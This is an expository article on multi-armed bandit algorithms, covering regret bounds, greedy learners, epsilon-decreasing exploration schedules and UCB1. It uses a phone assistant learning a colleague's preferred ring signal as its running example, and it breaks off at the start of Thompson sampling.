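# Multi-armed bandit methods for learning other people's preferences, and how exploration should decrease over time

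## The bandit problem when the rewards belong to other people

The multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an agent picks one of a fixed set of options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. The agent sees only that reward, not what the other arms would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines has to decide how many coins to spend finding out which one pays best. Medical trials were an early motivation, with treatments as the arms, and websites now use bandit methods to choose headlines, advertisements and recommendations.

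In the standard bandit problem, the gambler who chooses the machine also keeps the winnings. In many applications, the rewards go to people other than the one choosing. For example, a phone assistant that decides how loudly to announce a call affects everyone within earshot, and it can learn their preferences only by choosing a volume and observing their reactions. The mathematics of the bandit still applies, but some of its central quantities have a different meaning.

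### Arms, gaps and regret

Most of the theory concerns the stochastic bandit, which has K arms. Each arm a has a fixed mean reward μₐ that the agent does not know. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an arm and receives a random reward from it, independent of what happened in earlier rounds. T is called the horizon.

Suppose an assistant handles incoming calls on a phone in a shared office. For each call, it can make the phone vibrate, ring softly or ring at full volume. A colleague at the next desk either approves (a reward of 1) or disapproves (a reward of 0). The colleague approves of vibrating 70% of the time, the soft ring 50% and the full ring 40%. The reactions vary because they depend on things the assistant cannot observe, such as whether the colleague is in the middle of a sentence. The assistant doesn't know any of the three percentages at the start.

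Number the arms so that arm 1 is the best, with mean μ₁. The gap of arm a is Δₐ = μ₁ − μₐ, the average reward that the agent gives up each time it picks a instead of the best arm. In the office the gaps are 0 for vibrating, 0.2 for the soft ring and 0.3 for the full ring. Regret is the total given up over the whole horizon:

R(T) = T·μ₁ − (expected sum of the means of the arms picked in rounds 1 to T).

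A short rearrangement makes this quantity much easier to work with. In any round, the expected loss is the gap of whichever arm the agent picked. Instead of adding these losses round by round, one can sort the rounds by arm and add them arm by arm. Writing Nₐ(T) for the number of times the agent picks arm a in T rounds, and E for the expected value, this gives

R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)].

Regret is therefore the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. If the assistant vibrates for 80 calls out of 100, rings softly for 12 and rings fully for 8, it forgoes 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.8 approvals on average. Nearly every proof about bandits uses this identity, because it turns a question about rewards into a question about how often the agent picks each inferior arm.

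A learner is consistent if its average regret per round, R(T)/T, goes to zero as rounds accumulate. A consistent learner can keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. An assistant that permanently uses the full ring on every hundredth call is not consistent, because it keeps losing an average of 0.003 approvals per call.

### Why learning costs at least log T

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how to sample from several unknown populations to maximize the expected total in the long run. They proved a lower bound on regret for learners that are uniformly good, meaning that their regret grows more slowly than any power of T, however small, whatever the true means are. (Some textbooks reserve the word "consistent" for this stricter property.) The condition excludes rules such as "always vibrate", which has no regret in this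 office but a great deal in an office where people prefer a ring.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, restate the bound arm by arm. For yes-or-no rewards, and for large T, a uniformly good learner must pick each inferior arm a at least about

ln T / kl(μₐ, μ₁)

times on average. Here kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast evidence builds up against a success rate of q when the true rate is p. Multiplying each count by its gap and adding up gives a regret that grows at least in proportion to log T.

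The logarithm arises because a learner can never be quite sure that an arm is not the best. Suppose the assistant has tried the soft ring n times and the colleague approved half the time. The colleague may still like the soft ring slightly better than vibrating, and the assistant may have caught a bad run. The probability of such a run shrinks roughly like e^(−n·kl). But if the assistant wrongly gives up on the soft ring, it loses something on every remaining call, for a total loss proportional to T. To keep the product of this probability and this loss from growing with T, n has to grow like ln(T)/kl, so a longer horizon calls for more checking.

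In the office, kl(0.5, 0.7) is about 0.087 and kl(0.4, 0.7) about 0.192. The bound is therefore roughly 11.5 ln T soft rings and 5.2 ln T full rings, with a regret of about 3.9 ln T. At a thousand calls this is 79 soft rings, 36 full rings and 27 lost approvals, and at a million calls these figures only double. The soft ring needs more trials than the full ring because it is closer to the best arm and so harder to distinguish from it.

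These figures are not a strict minimum for a real office, because the bound holds only in the limit as the number of calls grows. Garivier and colleagues distinguish three phases. In the first, the learner picks all arms about equally often and regret grows almost linearly. In the second, differences between the arms start to show, and in the third, regret grows logarithmically. They warn that the third phase may often be out of reach in applications, especially with many arms. In their simulation of Thompson sampling, a method that picks each arm with the current probability that it is the best one, regret on a six-armed problem stayed below the supposed lower bound unless the horizon was extremely long. A few hundred calls in one office might well fall entirely within the first two phases, before regret slows to logarithmic growth.

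### When the payoff is someone else's

When the rewards belong to other people, someone has to decide whose reward counts before any learning begins. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a useful setting for thinking about this decision, a "socially intelligent personal agent" that has exactly one primary user and zero or more other stakeholders, the people its actions may affect. Its running example is a phone app that shares its user's location. Frank, the user, has promised to keep his mother informed of where he is when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who does not want his own location made public. A public post of Frank's location would also reveal Harold's, so the app shares it only with Frank's mother.

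Ajmeri and colleagues also simulated a society of 580 such agents, with preferences based on a survey of 58 university students. When the agents followed only their primary users' preferences, the worst-off person in an interaction received an average utility of −1.14. When the agents considered everyone's preferences and gave extra weight to the worst-off, the average was −0.57. These utilities depend partly on how the researchers set them, so the size of the difference matters less than the finding that ignoring bystanders leaves some of them worse off. The simulated agents were given these preferences, but an agent in an unfamiliar office would have no survey and would have to learn them by trial, which bandit methods are designed to do.

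In the shared office, the owner of the phone is the primary user and the colleague is another stakeholder. Suppose for simplicity that the owner notices all three signals equally well and does not mind which one the assistant uses. The colleague's approval is then the only reward, and the problem is an ordinary three-armed bandit. With two colleagues who disagree, there would be two sets of mean rewards and possibly two best arms, and regret would be undefined until someone chose how to combine the two sets.

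The feedback also changes. A gambler at a slot machine observes the coins he wants, whereas the colleague wants an undisturbed afternoon and the assistant observes a nod, a frown or a complaint. Ajmeri and colleagues include sanctions of this kind in their model, as reactions that an agent may attract by respecting or breaking a social norm. Other systems rely on ratings, comparisons or choices. All of these are evidence about the payoff, and the regret theorems hold for whatever number the agent records as its reward. Suppose the colleague politely nods at the full ring 75% of the time but is content with it only 40% of the time. A consistent learner will then settle on the full ring. Its regret per round, measured in nods, goes to zero, but the colleague keeps losing 0.3 per call compared with vibrating, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

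Finally, the agent experiments on people. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses a coin, but each time the agent tries the full ring, somebody hears it while working. The regret identity counts these trials, since E[Nₐ(T)] is the expected number of times that people have to put up with arm a, but it doesn't show how the trials are distributed among them. Eighty soft rings produce the same regret whether one colleague hears all of them or ten colleagues hear eight each. Medicine has long faced the same difficulty, because testing an inferior treatment means giving it to a particular patient as their care.

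### How a purely greedy learner gets stuck

Exploration can burden other people, and a purely greedy learner does none after trying each arm once. From then on, it always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. This seems considerate because the learner never again picks an arm that looks worse than another. The table shows one possible run in the office.

| Call | Signal | Colleague | Average for vibrating | Average for soft ring | Average for full ring |
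|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vibrate | disapproves | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | soft ring | approves | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 3 | full ring | disapproves | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | soft ring | disapproves | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | soft ring | disapproves | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | soft ring | approves | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | soft ring | disapproves | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 8 | soft ring | approves | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

After the third call, the assistant will always choose the soft ring. That signal has already earned one approval, so its average can fall towards zero but never reach it, while the averages of the other two stay at exactly zero because the assistant never uses them again. This loses 0.2 approvals per call. The assistant will learn very accurately that the colleague approves of the soft ring half the time, but its estimate of vibrating will still rest on a single unlucky call. Underrating an arm harms a greedy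 learner more than overrating one, because the learner keeps picking an overrated arm and discovers the mistake, but stops collecting the evidence needed to correct an underrated one.

The first three reactions in the table occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. The assistant abandons vibrating for good whenever the colleague dislikes the first vibration and likes at least one of the two first rings, which has probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.21. Longer runs of reactions can also make it do so, so expected regret is at least 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042 per call after the first three calls. That comes to at least 42 lost approvals over a thousand calls and 420 over ten thousand, whereas the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 27 and 36.

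Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* that a greedy learner facing yes-or-no rewards almost surely settles on a single arm for good. If the colleague's reactions to each signal were written down in advance, each signal's running average would have a lowest point. The learner settles on the arm whose lowest point is highest, because every other arm's average eventually drops below that level and the learner never chooses that arm again. An arm's true mean influences the outcome but does not decide it, and one bad first reaction can be enough to rule an arm out. Knowing how the arms relate to one another does not always help. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a greedy learner with such knowledge still becomes permanently stuck on an inferior "decoy" arm with a probability that does not shrink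 over time.

A greedy rule can still work well when the horizon is short. Zhou and colleagues study a modified rule that scores each arm as (successes + α) / (trials + β), as if the agent had already seen some favourable results for every arm. With α = β = 2, the assistant in the table would have scored the soft ring at 0.60 after the fifth call and the other two signals at 0.67, so it would have gone back to one of them on the sixth. Larger values of α and β make a permanent mistake exponentially less likely but lead to more trials of inferior arms early on. For any fixed values, regret still grows linearly in the end, but the slope can be so small that the growth is barely noticeable over a realistic number of rounds. In their simulations, well-calibrated versions matched or outperformed Thompson sampling and other leading methods. The main danger is therefore taking the first few reactions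 at face value, and how much exploration is worthwhile depends on how many rounds remain to benefit from it.

A learner that has to work over any horizon needs to keep exploring. *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir of the statistician, describes a simple method he found in 1952. With two arms, the learner picks the one with the higher average reward except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it picks the arm it has tried less often. Its average reward per round converges to that of the better arm. The forced trials never stop, so the learner can recover from early bad luck, and they become rare enough that the average reward lost to them per round approaches zero. Epsilon-decreasing exploration uses the same idea with random trials instead of scheduled ones.

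## Exploration that decreases over time

Robbins's learner returned to its less-tried arm at times fixed in advance, whereas epsilon-decreasing exploration explores at random times. In each round, the agent chooses an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses the arm with the best average so far, and it lowers ε over time. Early random choices are valuable because the averages are based on very few reactions. Later ones mostly confirm the agent's existing estimates, while people still have to put up with them. The difficult part is deciding how fast to lower ε.

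### The algorithm

Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, makes the schedule an input to the algorithm: a list of probabilities ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and so on, each between 0 and 1. In round t, the agent takes these steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below εₜ, pick one of the K arms at random, each with probability 1/K.
3. Otherwise, pick the arm with the highest average reward so far, breaking ties at random.
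4. Observe the reward, then update that arm's average and its number of trials.

The random pick in step 2 can land on the arm that already looks best, so with three signals and ε = 0.3, the assistant in the shared office chooses a different signal on only 20% of calls. If ε never changes, this is ordinary epsilon-greedy. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) uses the name "ε-decreasing" for versions in which ε falls, and gives min(1, ε₀/t) as a simple example, where the user chooses ε₀.

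The agent can lose reward through its random choices or through mistakes about which arm is best. Write Δ̄ for the average gap over all K arms, including the best one. Then

R(T) = Δ̄ · Σₜ εₜ + Σₜ (1 − εₜ) · E[gap of the arm that looks best in round t].

The sum with Δ̄ in front is the regret from exploration. The other sum is the regret from exploitation errors, which occur when the agent picks the arm with the highest average but a different arm is really better. In the office, Δ̄ = (0 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3, or one sixth, so six random choices lose one approval on average. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the regret of epsilon-greedy this way and notes that the split also applies to the purely greedy learner, whose regret comes entirely from exploitation errors.

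### When the method is consistent

The method is consistent if the ε values add up to infinity and also go to zero.

The infinite sum ensures that the algorithm keeps trying every arm. In round t, random exploration picks a given arm with probability εₜ/K, independently of other rounds. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability, state that with probability 1, infinitely many of a series of independent events occur if their probabilities add up to infinity, and only finitely many occur if the probabilities add up to a finite number.

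If the sum is infinite, the agent keeps trying every arm. By the law of large numbers, each arm's average converges to its true mean, so from some round onwards the best arm has the highest average. If the sum is finite, the random choices eventually stop. The agent then behaves like the greedy learner of the previous section and can get stuck in the same way, although it starts with more evidence.

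Letting ε go to zero controls the loss from exploration. Over T rounds, the average loss per round is Δ̄ times the mean of the first T values of ε, and that mean goes to zero if ε does. A constant ε of 0.1 fails because the assistant loses a sixtieth of an approval per call forever. But only the mean has to go to zero. Robbins's forced trials, for example, amount to an ε that keeps jumping between 0 and 1 while its mean goes to zero. If ε never rises, its mean goes to zero exactly when ε does.

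The same pair of conditions appears in reinforcement learning, where an action can also change the situation the agent faces next. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call a learner "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if it tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its choices become greedy in the limit with probability 1. A bandit is the special case with a single state. Singh and colleagues prove that an exploration probability of c/n meets both conditions, where n is the number of visits to the state and c lies between 0 and 1. They need an extended Borel–Cantelli lemma because one random choice can affect the probabilities of later ones.

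A schedule can meet both conditions and still explore too much or too little. Setting ε = 1/ln t meets them, but 7% of choices are still random at the millionth round. Setting ε = 1/(t ln t) also meets them, since its sum grows like ln ln t, but it produces only three or four random choices in the first million rounds. An assistant that has bad luck early under this second schedule could keep making choices the colleague dislikes for the colleague's entire career.

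### A schedule with logarithmic regret

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that a schedule proportional to 1/t can achieve regret of order log T. For rewards between 0 and 1, they set

εₜ = min{1, cK/(d²t)}.

The number d must be positive and no larger than the smallest gap between the best arm and an inferior one. The positive number c scales the amount of exploration. The agent chooses entirely at random up to round cK/d², and then ε falls in proportion to 1/t.

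In the office, the smallest gap is 0.2. Setting d = 0.2, c = 5 and K = 3 gives cK/d² = 15/0.04 = 375, so ε = min{1, 375/t}. The first 375 calls are random, about 125 for each signal. The probability of a random choice falls to a half by call 750 and to 3.75% by call 10,000.

The theorem shows that the probability of the agent picking a given inferior arm in round t is at most c/(d²t) plus terms that shrink faster than 1/t, provided that c is large enough. The bound holds from round cK/d² onwards. (The printed statement has cK/d, but the proof needs cK/d².) Adding up the bound over T rounds gives regret of order (K/d²) ln T. The theorem limits the chance of a mistake in each round, whereas most regret theorems limit only the total loss and so allow an occasional bad stretch late on.

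The proof treats random choices and exploitation errors separately. At step t, the algorithm randomly picks inferior arm j with probability εₜ/K, which equals c/(d²t). The rest of the proof shows that exploitation errors become rarer than these random picks.

If the assistant exploits and picks the soft ring, the soft ring's average must be at least as high as the average for vibrating, although its true mean is lower by Δ. So at least one of the two averages is off by Δ/2 or more in the soft ring's favour. For an arm with s trials, the probability of such an error is at most e^(−Δ²s/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average strays far from its mean.

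The argument also needs s to be large. Let x be half the expected number of random trials that an arm has received by round t. Bernstein's inequality, a similar result that takes variance into account, shows that the actual number is x or less with probability at most e^(−x/5). Combining the two inequalities, the probability of picking arm j in round t is at most

εₜ/K + 2x·e^(−x/5) + (4/d²)·e^(−d²⌊x⌋/2),

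where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. After the initial random phase, x grows like (c/2d²) ln t. That turns the exponentials into powers of t: e^(−x/5) shrinks like t^(−c/(10d²)), and e^(−d²x/2) like t^(−c/4). Both shrink faster than 1/t if c is greater than 4 and greater than 10d².

Auer and colleagues give c > 5 as an example of a large enough c. Their printed proof uses c/d² where summing the ε values gives c/(2d²), so both thresholds appear to be half their true values. Even with the correction, c > 5 is large enough whenever d is below 0.7, as it is in the office.

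### Choosing c and d

To use this schedule, a designer has to choose d, a lower bound on the smallest gap, before the agent has learned anything about the gaps. A rough calculation shows the effect of setting d too high. After n trials of vibrating, the probability that its observed approval rate is no higher than the soft ring's true rate is roughly e^(−n·kl), where kl is the divergence from the previous section, about 0.087 in the office. The schedule gives each arm about (c/d²) ln t random trials by round t, so this probability shrinks like t^(−p), with p = kl·c/d². If p is above 1, the expected number of these errors stays bounded however long the agent runs. If d is so high that p is below 1, the expected number grows like T^(1−p), which is faster than logarithmic growth.

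With c = 5 and d = 0.2, p is about 11. By this estimate, the assistant explores roughly ten times as much as it needs to in this office. The extra exploration secures a guarantee that holds for every set of reward distributions between 0 and 1 with gaps of at least d.

Now suppose the colleague approves of the soft ring 65% of the time, not 50%, and the designer still uses d = 0.2. The true smallest gap is now 0.05, so kl drops to 0.0058, p drops to 0.72, and errors grow like T^0.28. The method remains consistent because the ε values still sum to infinity, but its regret is no longer logarithmic. Setting c too small has the same effect. In the original example, c = 0.05 gives ε = min{1, 3.75/t}, so the method makes only about 33 random choices in 10,000 calls. With p at 0.11, errors grow almost linearly, like T^0.89.

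Setting d too low is safe but lengthens the random phase. Halving it to 0.1 makes that phase four times as long, or 1,500 calls. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls the bound's dependence on d suboptimal and says that performance degrades quickly unless d is close to the true smallest gap. UCB achieves logarithmic regret without needing any such estimate.

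The proven bound on when exploitation errors end is also conservative. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) gives a round after which, with high probability, a c/t schedule with a large enough c picks inferior arms only through random choices. That round is 10K·ln(T³/γ)/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap and γ sets the probability of failure. For the office with T = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, it is about 24,000, which is past the horizon. In practice, the assistant would stop making exploitation errors much sooner. By a normal approximation, the chance that the soft ring is ahead of vibrating after 375 random calls is about one in 2,000.

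### The 2002 experiments

Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven problems with yes-or-no rewards. They ran each for 100,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs. Three of the problems had two arms, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.55 and 0.45. The other four had ten arms. Three of these used the same three pairs of success rates, with one better arm and nine identical worse ones. The last had one arm at 0.9 and three each at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

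The researchers set d to the true gap between the best and second-best arms. They tuned c separately for each problem because no single value worked reasonably well on all seven. With this tuning, the method was almost always the best of those compared. The main exceptions were the ten-armed problem with mixed success rates and the one with success rates of 0.55 against 0.45. The researchers attributed these exceptions to random exploration dividing its trials evenly among the arms, which hurts the method when many arms are inferior, especially if some are much worse than others.

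When c was badly tuned, performance got worse quickly on every problem except the one with nine arms at 0.8. In the first round of tests, on the two-armed problem with rates of 0.9 and 0.8, regret grew linearly when c was too small, and logarithmically but steeply when c was too large.

The method achieved these results with information that nobody would have in practice. A tuned version of UCB usually came close without being given the gap. The theorem's safe values of c can also require a lot of random exploration. With c = 5 on the ten-armed problem with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the random phase would last 5,000 rounds, and about 20,000 of the 100,000 choices would be random in total. An assistant learning from a real colleague wouldn't know the true gap or have a hundred trial runs to find a better c.

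### A schedule that does not need the gaps

With a slower schedule, the agent doesn't need to know d. Suppose ε falls like t^(−β), with β between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent has made about t^(1−β) random choices by round t. An average of s rewards is typically off by about 1/√s, so the arms' averages are off by about t^(−(1−β)/2). The agent can tell two arms apart if they differ by much more than this. If they differ by less, it may pick the worse one, but it then loses less than this amount of reward on average.

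Exploitation errors therefore add at most about t^(−(1−β)/2) to the regret in round t, while random choices add at most t^(−β). Raising β reduces the regret from exploration but makes the averages less accurate. The two bounds are equal when β = (1 − β)/2, which gives β = 1/3. Each round then adds about t^(−1/3), so the total regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3).

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) states the result with the missing factors. If εₜ = t^(−1/3)·(K log t)^(1/3), capped at 1, expected regret is at most of order t^(2/3)·(K log t)^(1/3) at every round t. The agent doesn't need to know the gaps or the horizon. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) makes the same trade-off for visitors who belong to different segments, each with its own best arm. The averages for a small segment can improve only as fast as its members arrive.

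The drawback is that the agent explores just as much when the arms are easy to tell apart. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives lower bounds on the regret caused by random choices alone. This regret is at least of order log T for a schedule of C/t, and at least of order T^α for a schedule of order 1/t^(1−α). For t^(−1/3), α is 2/3, so regret would grow like T^(2/3) even if the colleague loved vibrating and hated both rings, because the assistant would keep testing the rings long after the answer was obvious.

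Slow decay is harder to avoid when the best arm depends on a context that varies from round to round, such as the time of day or who is in the room. *Kernel ε-Greedy for Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates* (2023) reports that no epsilon-greedy method can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3) in such problems. For the more flexible models it studies, the best exploration probability falls no faster than t^(−1/5), and regret grows at least as fast as T^(4/5).

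### Explore-first

The simplest way to reduce exploration over time is to do all of it at the start. An explore-first agent tries each of the K arms m times, then keeps to the one with the best average. Exploration adds at most Km to the regret. The averages are off by about √(log T/m), so exploitation errors add at most about T·√(log T/m). Balancing these two bounds gives m of order (T/K)^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3) and regret of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). This matches the regret of the t^(−1/3) schedule, but choosing m requires knowing the horizon T in advance.

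For 10,000 calls in the office, leaving out constant factors, m is about 468. The assistant would test signals on roughly 1,400 calls and lose 234 approvals by doing so. An agent that knows the horizon can also spread these trials evenly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* obtains its guarantee with a fixed ε that, apart from a term for the failure probability, is proportional to (K log T/T)^(1/3). Here ε is about 0.14, which also gives about 1,400 random choices in 10,000 calls. Slivkins calls explore-first's performance during its exploration phase "terrible" and considers it usually better to spread exploration out. In the office, this would spare the colleague 1,400 consecutive calls in which the assistant chooses signals regardless of earlier reactions.

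The two approaches differ more in how they handle mistakes. An explore-first agent cannot change its choice once it has committed to an arm, however bad later rewards are. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) calculate how much regret this restriction adds for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. If the agent knows the gap Δ, the best fixed number of trials gives regret of about 4 ln T/Δ. If the agent instead alternates between the arms until their averages are far enough apart, then commits, regret falls to ln T/Δ, because the test ends early when the averages separate quickly. An agent that never commits can reduce regret to ln T/(2Δ).

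If the gap is unknown, no fixed number of trials gives logarithmic regret across all problems. A test long enough to detect a small gap wastes most of its trials when the gap is large. Explore-first therefore depends on knowing the gap, much as the 1/t schedule does. Agents that use the data to decide when to commit can reach a regret of 4 ln T/Δ, compared with 2 ln T/Δ for agents that never commit.

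### The schedules in the office

The table gives the expected number of random choices that the assistant makes under each of four schedules. Dividing each number by six gives the expected number of approvals lost to exploration.

| Schedule | By call 1,000 | By call 10,000 | By call 100,000 | By call 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ε = 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| min{1, 375/t} | 742 | 1,606 | 2,469 | 3,333 |
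| min{1, (3 ln t/t)^(1/3)} | 374 | about 1,970 | about 10,000 | about 50,000 |
| 0.99^t | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Over the first 10,000 calls, the 375/t schedule makes 375 random choices at first and about 375 × ln(10,000/375), or 1,231, afterward. Together, these 1,606 choices lose 268 approvals. Exploitation errors should add less than one, since the assistant has plenty of evidence by the time it starts relying on the averages. The Lai–Robbins formula gives a loss of about 36 approvals for the same horizon, so nearly all of the excess comes from random choices the office did not need.

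A constant ε of 0.1 makes only 1,000 random choices in 10,000 calls, which loses 167 approvals. It makes more exploitation errors at the start because it begins relying on the averages almost immediately. If an unlucky first reaction makes vibrating look worse than it is, the assistant vibrates again only when a random choice selects that signal, which takes about thirty calls on average. But the constant schedule would do worse over 10,000 calls only if these errors lost another 100 approvals, the equivalent of 500 mistaken soft rings. The two schedules have made the same number of random choices after about 18,300 calls. From then on, the constant schedule falls further behind, and by a million calls it has made thirty times as many random choices as 375/t.

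This may help explain why decreasing ε has sometimes brought little benefit in experiments. Vermorel and Mohri, in *Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms and Empirical Evaluation*, found plain epsilon-greedy often hard to beat. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) reports that they saw no practical advantage in the decreasing versions, and for that reason uses only fixed values in its own experiments. Over a short horizon, a small constant ε can easily lose less reward than a 1/t schedule with a long random phase.

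Exponential decay looks similar to the other decreasing schedules at first. Under ε = 0.99^t, the assistant still chooses at random on 37% of calls around call 100. But these probabilities sum to only 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, so it makes about 99 random choices in total, or 33 for each signal. After call 1,000, the expected number of further random choices is 0.004. A normal approximation based on these trials alone gives a chance of about one in 160 that vibrating ends up looking no better than the soft ring's true 50%. If the soft ring's approval rate were 65%, the corresponding chance would be about one in four. An assistant that settles on the soft ring this way has almost no chance of correcting itself, and regret grows linearly. A slower rate such as 0.9999^t allows about 10,000 random choices, but the sum is still finite, so a wrong choice can become permanent.

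When the horizon is short, how feedback arrives can matter as much as the formula. In *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, Che, McInerney and colleagues (2025) studied recommendations of new films on a platform that updates its estimates only after a whole batch of users has responded. They simulated users with models fitted to MovieLens and Netflix ratings, and averaged regret over 1,000 problems for each setting. On the MovieLens data, with five films and 5,000 users arriving in ten equal batches, exploring only in the first batch gave an average regret of 0.074, compared with 0.145 for the best constant ε chosen with hindsight. In another setting, with ten films and 500 users, the first batch contained only 2% of the users, which is about ten people, or roughly one per film. Exploring only in that batch gave an average regret of 0.625, worse than the 0.496 from the constant ε.

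Che and colleagues also computed schedules directly. Their method starts from prior beliefs about how much users will like each film. It simulates how much a given amount of exploration would improve later recommendations, and adjusts the ε values to minimize expected regret. Repeating the calculation after each batch gave a regret of 0.074 in the five-film case and 0.320 in the ten-film case, which equalled or beat both simpler rules. The platform doesn't need to know the gaps, but it needs a prior, a horizon and a forecast of how many users will arrive. In the tests, the method performed well even with a crude prior and inaccurate forecasts.

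No schedule helps much if there are too many arms for the time available. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) tested εₜ = 100/(100 + t) over 1,000 rounds and found that regret rose as the number of arms increased. This schedule makes about 240 random choices, which is about 24 per arm with ten arms. With a thousand arms, the random choices leave at least three quarters of them untried.

| Schedule | Formula | Regret | Knowledge needed | How it fails |
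|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | εₜ = ε | Linear, at least ε·Δ̄·T | None | Random choices continue at the same rate forever |
| 1/t | min{1, cK/(d²t)} | Order (K/d²) log T | A lower bound d on the smallest gap, and a large enough c | If d is too high or c too low, errors can grow as a power of T; if d is too low, the random phase is very long |
| Polynomial | min{1, (K log t/t)^(1/3)} | Order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3) | None | Explores heavily even when the best arm is obvious |
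| Exponential | r^t, with r < 1 | Linear in the long run | The horizon and rough gaps, to choose r | Exploration runs out and the agent can stay on an inferior arm |
| Explore-first | m trials of each arm, then the best average | Order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3), or order log T if the gap is also known | The horizon | The agent cannot undo a wrong commitment |

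## Alternatives to exploring at random

When an epsilon-decreasing agent explores, it ignores everything it has learned. In the shared office, it is as likely to pick the full ring as the soft ring, even after the colleague has shown that the full ring is worse. UCB1 and Thompson sampling, the two best-known alternatives, use the reactions so far to decide which arms are still worth trying, and neither needs to know the gaps between arms in advance.

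### UCB1

Auer and colleagues proposed UCB1 in the same 2002 paper as the 1/t schedule. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent takes these steps:

1. Try each arm once.
2. In every later round, score each arm as its average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm.
3. Pick the arm with the highest score, observe the reward, and update the arm's average and count.

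The score is an optimistic guess at the arm's true mean. An arm can score highly because it has done well or because the agent has hardly tried it. Each trial shrinks the bonus of the arm tried, while ln t slowly raises the bonuses of the others, so the agent eventually returns to every arm. *Lecture 10* (Brunskill, 2026) notes that a fixed bonus of 5 can lead to linear regret. Adding the same amount to every average leaves their order unchanged, so the agent would make the same choices as a greedy learner.

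The table shows UCB1 applied to the sequence of reactions that trapped the greedy learner. In that sequence, the colleague disliked the first vibration and the first full ring but liked the first soft ring.

| Before call | Score for vibrating | Score for soft ring | Score for full ring | UCB1 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 1 + 1.48 = 2.48 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | soft ring |
| 5 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | soft ring |
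| 6 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | 0.33 + 1.04 = 1.37 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | vibrating or full ring |

The greedy learner never vibrated again. UCB1 leaves the soft ring on the sixth call, after two disapprovals in a row.

Brunskill's lecture briefly explains why the assistant also stops trying bad arms. It uses a version of UCB in which the bonus depends on the horizon T instead of the current round t, so an arm's score changes only when the assistant tries that arm. Suppose the score for vibrating never falls below its true mean of 0.7, and the score for the soft ring is below 0.7 after u trials. Vibrating then always has the higher score, so the assistant never picks the soft ring again. Both conditions hold with high probability if u is a large enough multiple of ln T/Δ².

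For UCB1 itself, Auer and colleagues prove that an arm with gap Δ gets at most 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3 trials on average. Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives

R(T) ≤ 8 · Σ (ln T/Δₐ) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δₐ,

where both sums run over the inferior arms. The worse an arm is, the fewer trials it gets. Under the 1/t schedule, by contrast, the smallest gap determines how often the agent tries every arm.

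UCB1 also does better than uniform exploration when the gaps are least favorable. An arm with gap Δ can add at most ΔT to the regret over T rounds, and by the bound above it adds at most about 8 ln T/Δ. The smaller of these two limits is greatest when Δ is near √(ln T/T), where both are of order √(T ln T). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* contrasts this rate of roughly √T with the T^(2/3) of uniform exploration.

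### Thompson sampling

William Thompson described the first bandit algorithm in 1933, but its regret remained poorly understood until 2012. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean and draws at random from these distributions. For yes-or-no rewards, the version in *Online Learning* (2018) starts from the uniform distribution, known as Beta(1, 1), under which every approval rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each round then has three steps:

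1. For each arm with s approvals and f disapprovals so far, draw a number θₐ from the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).
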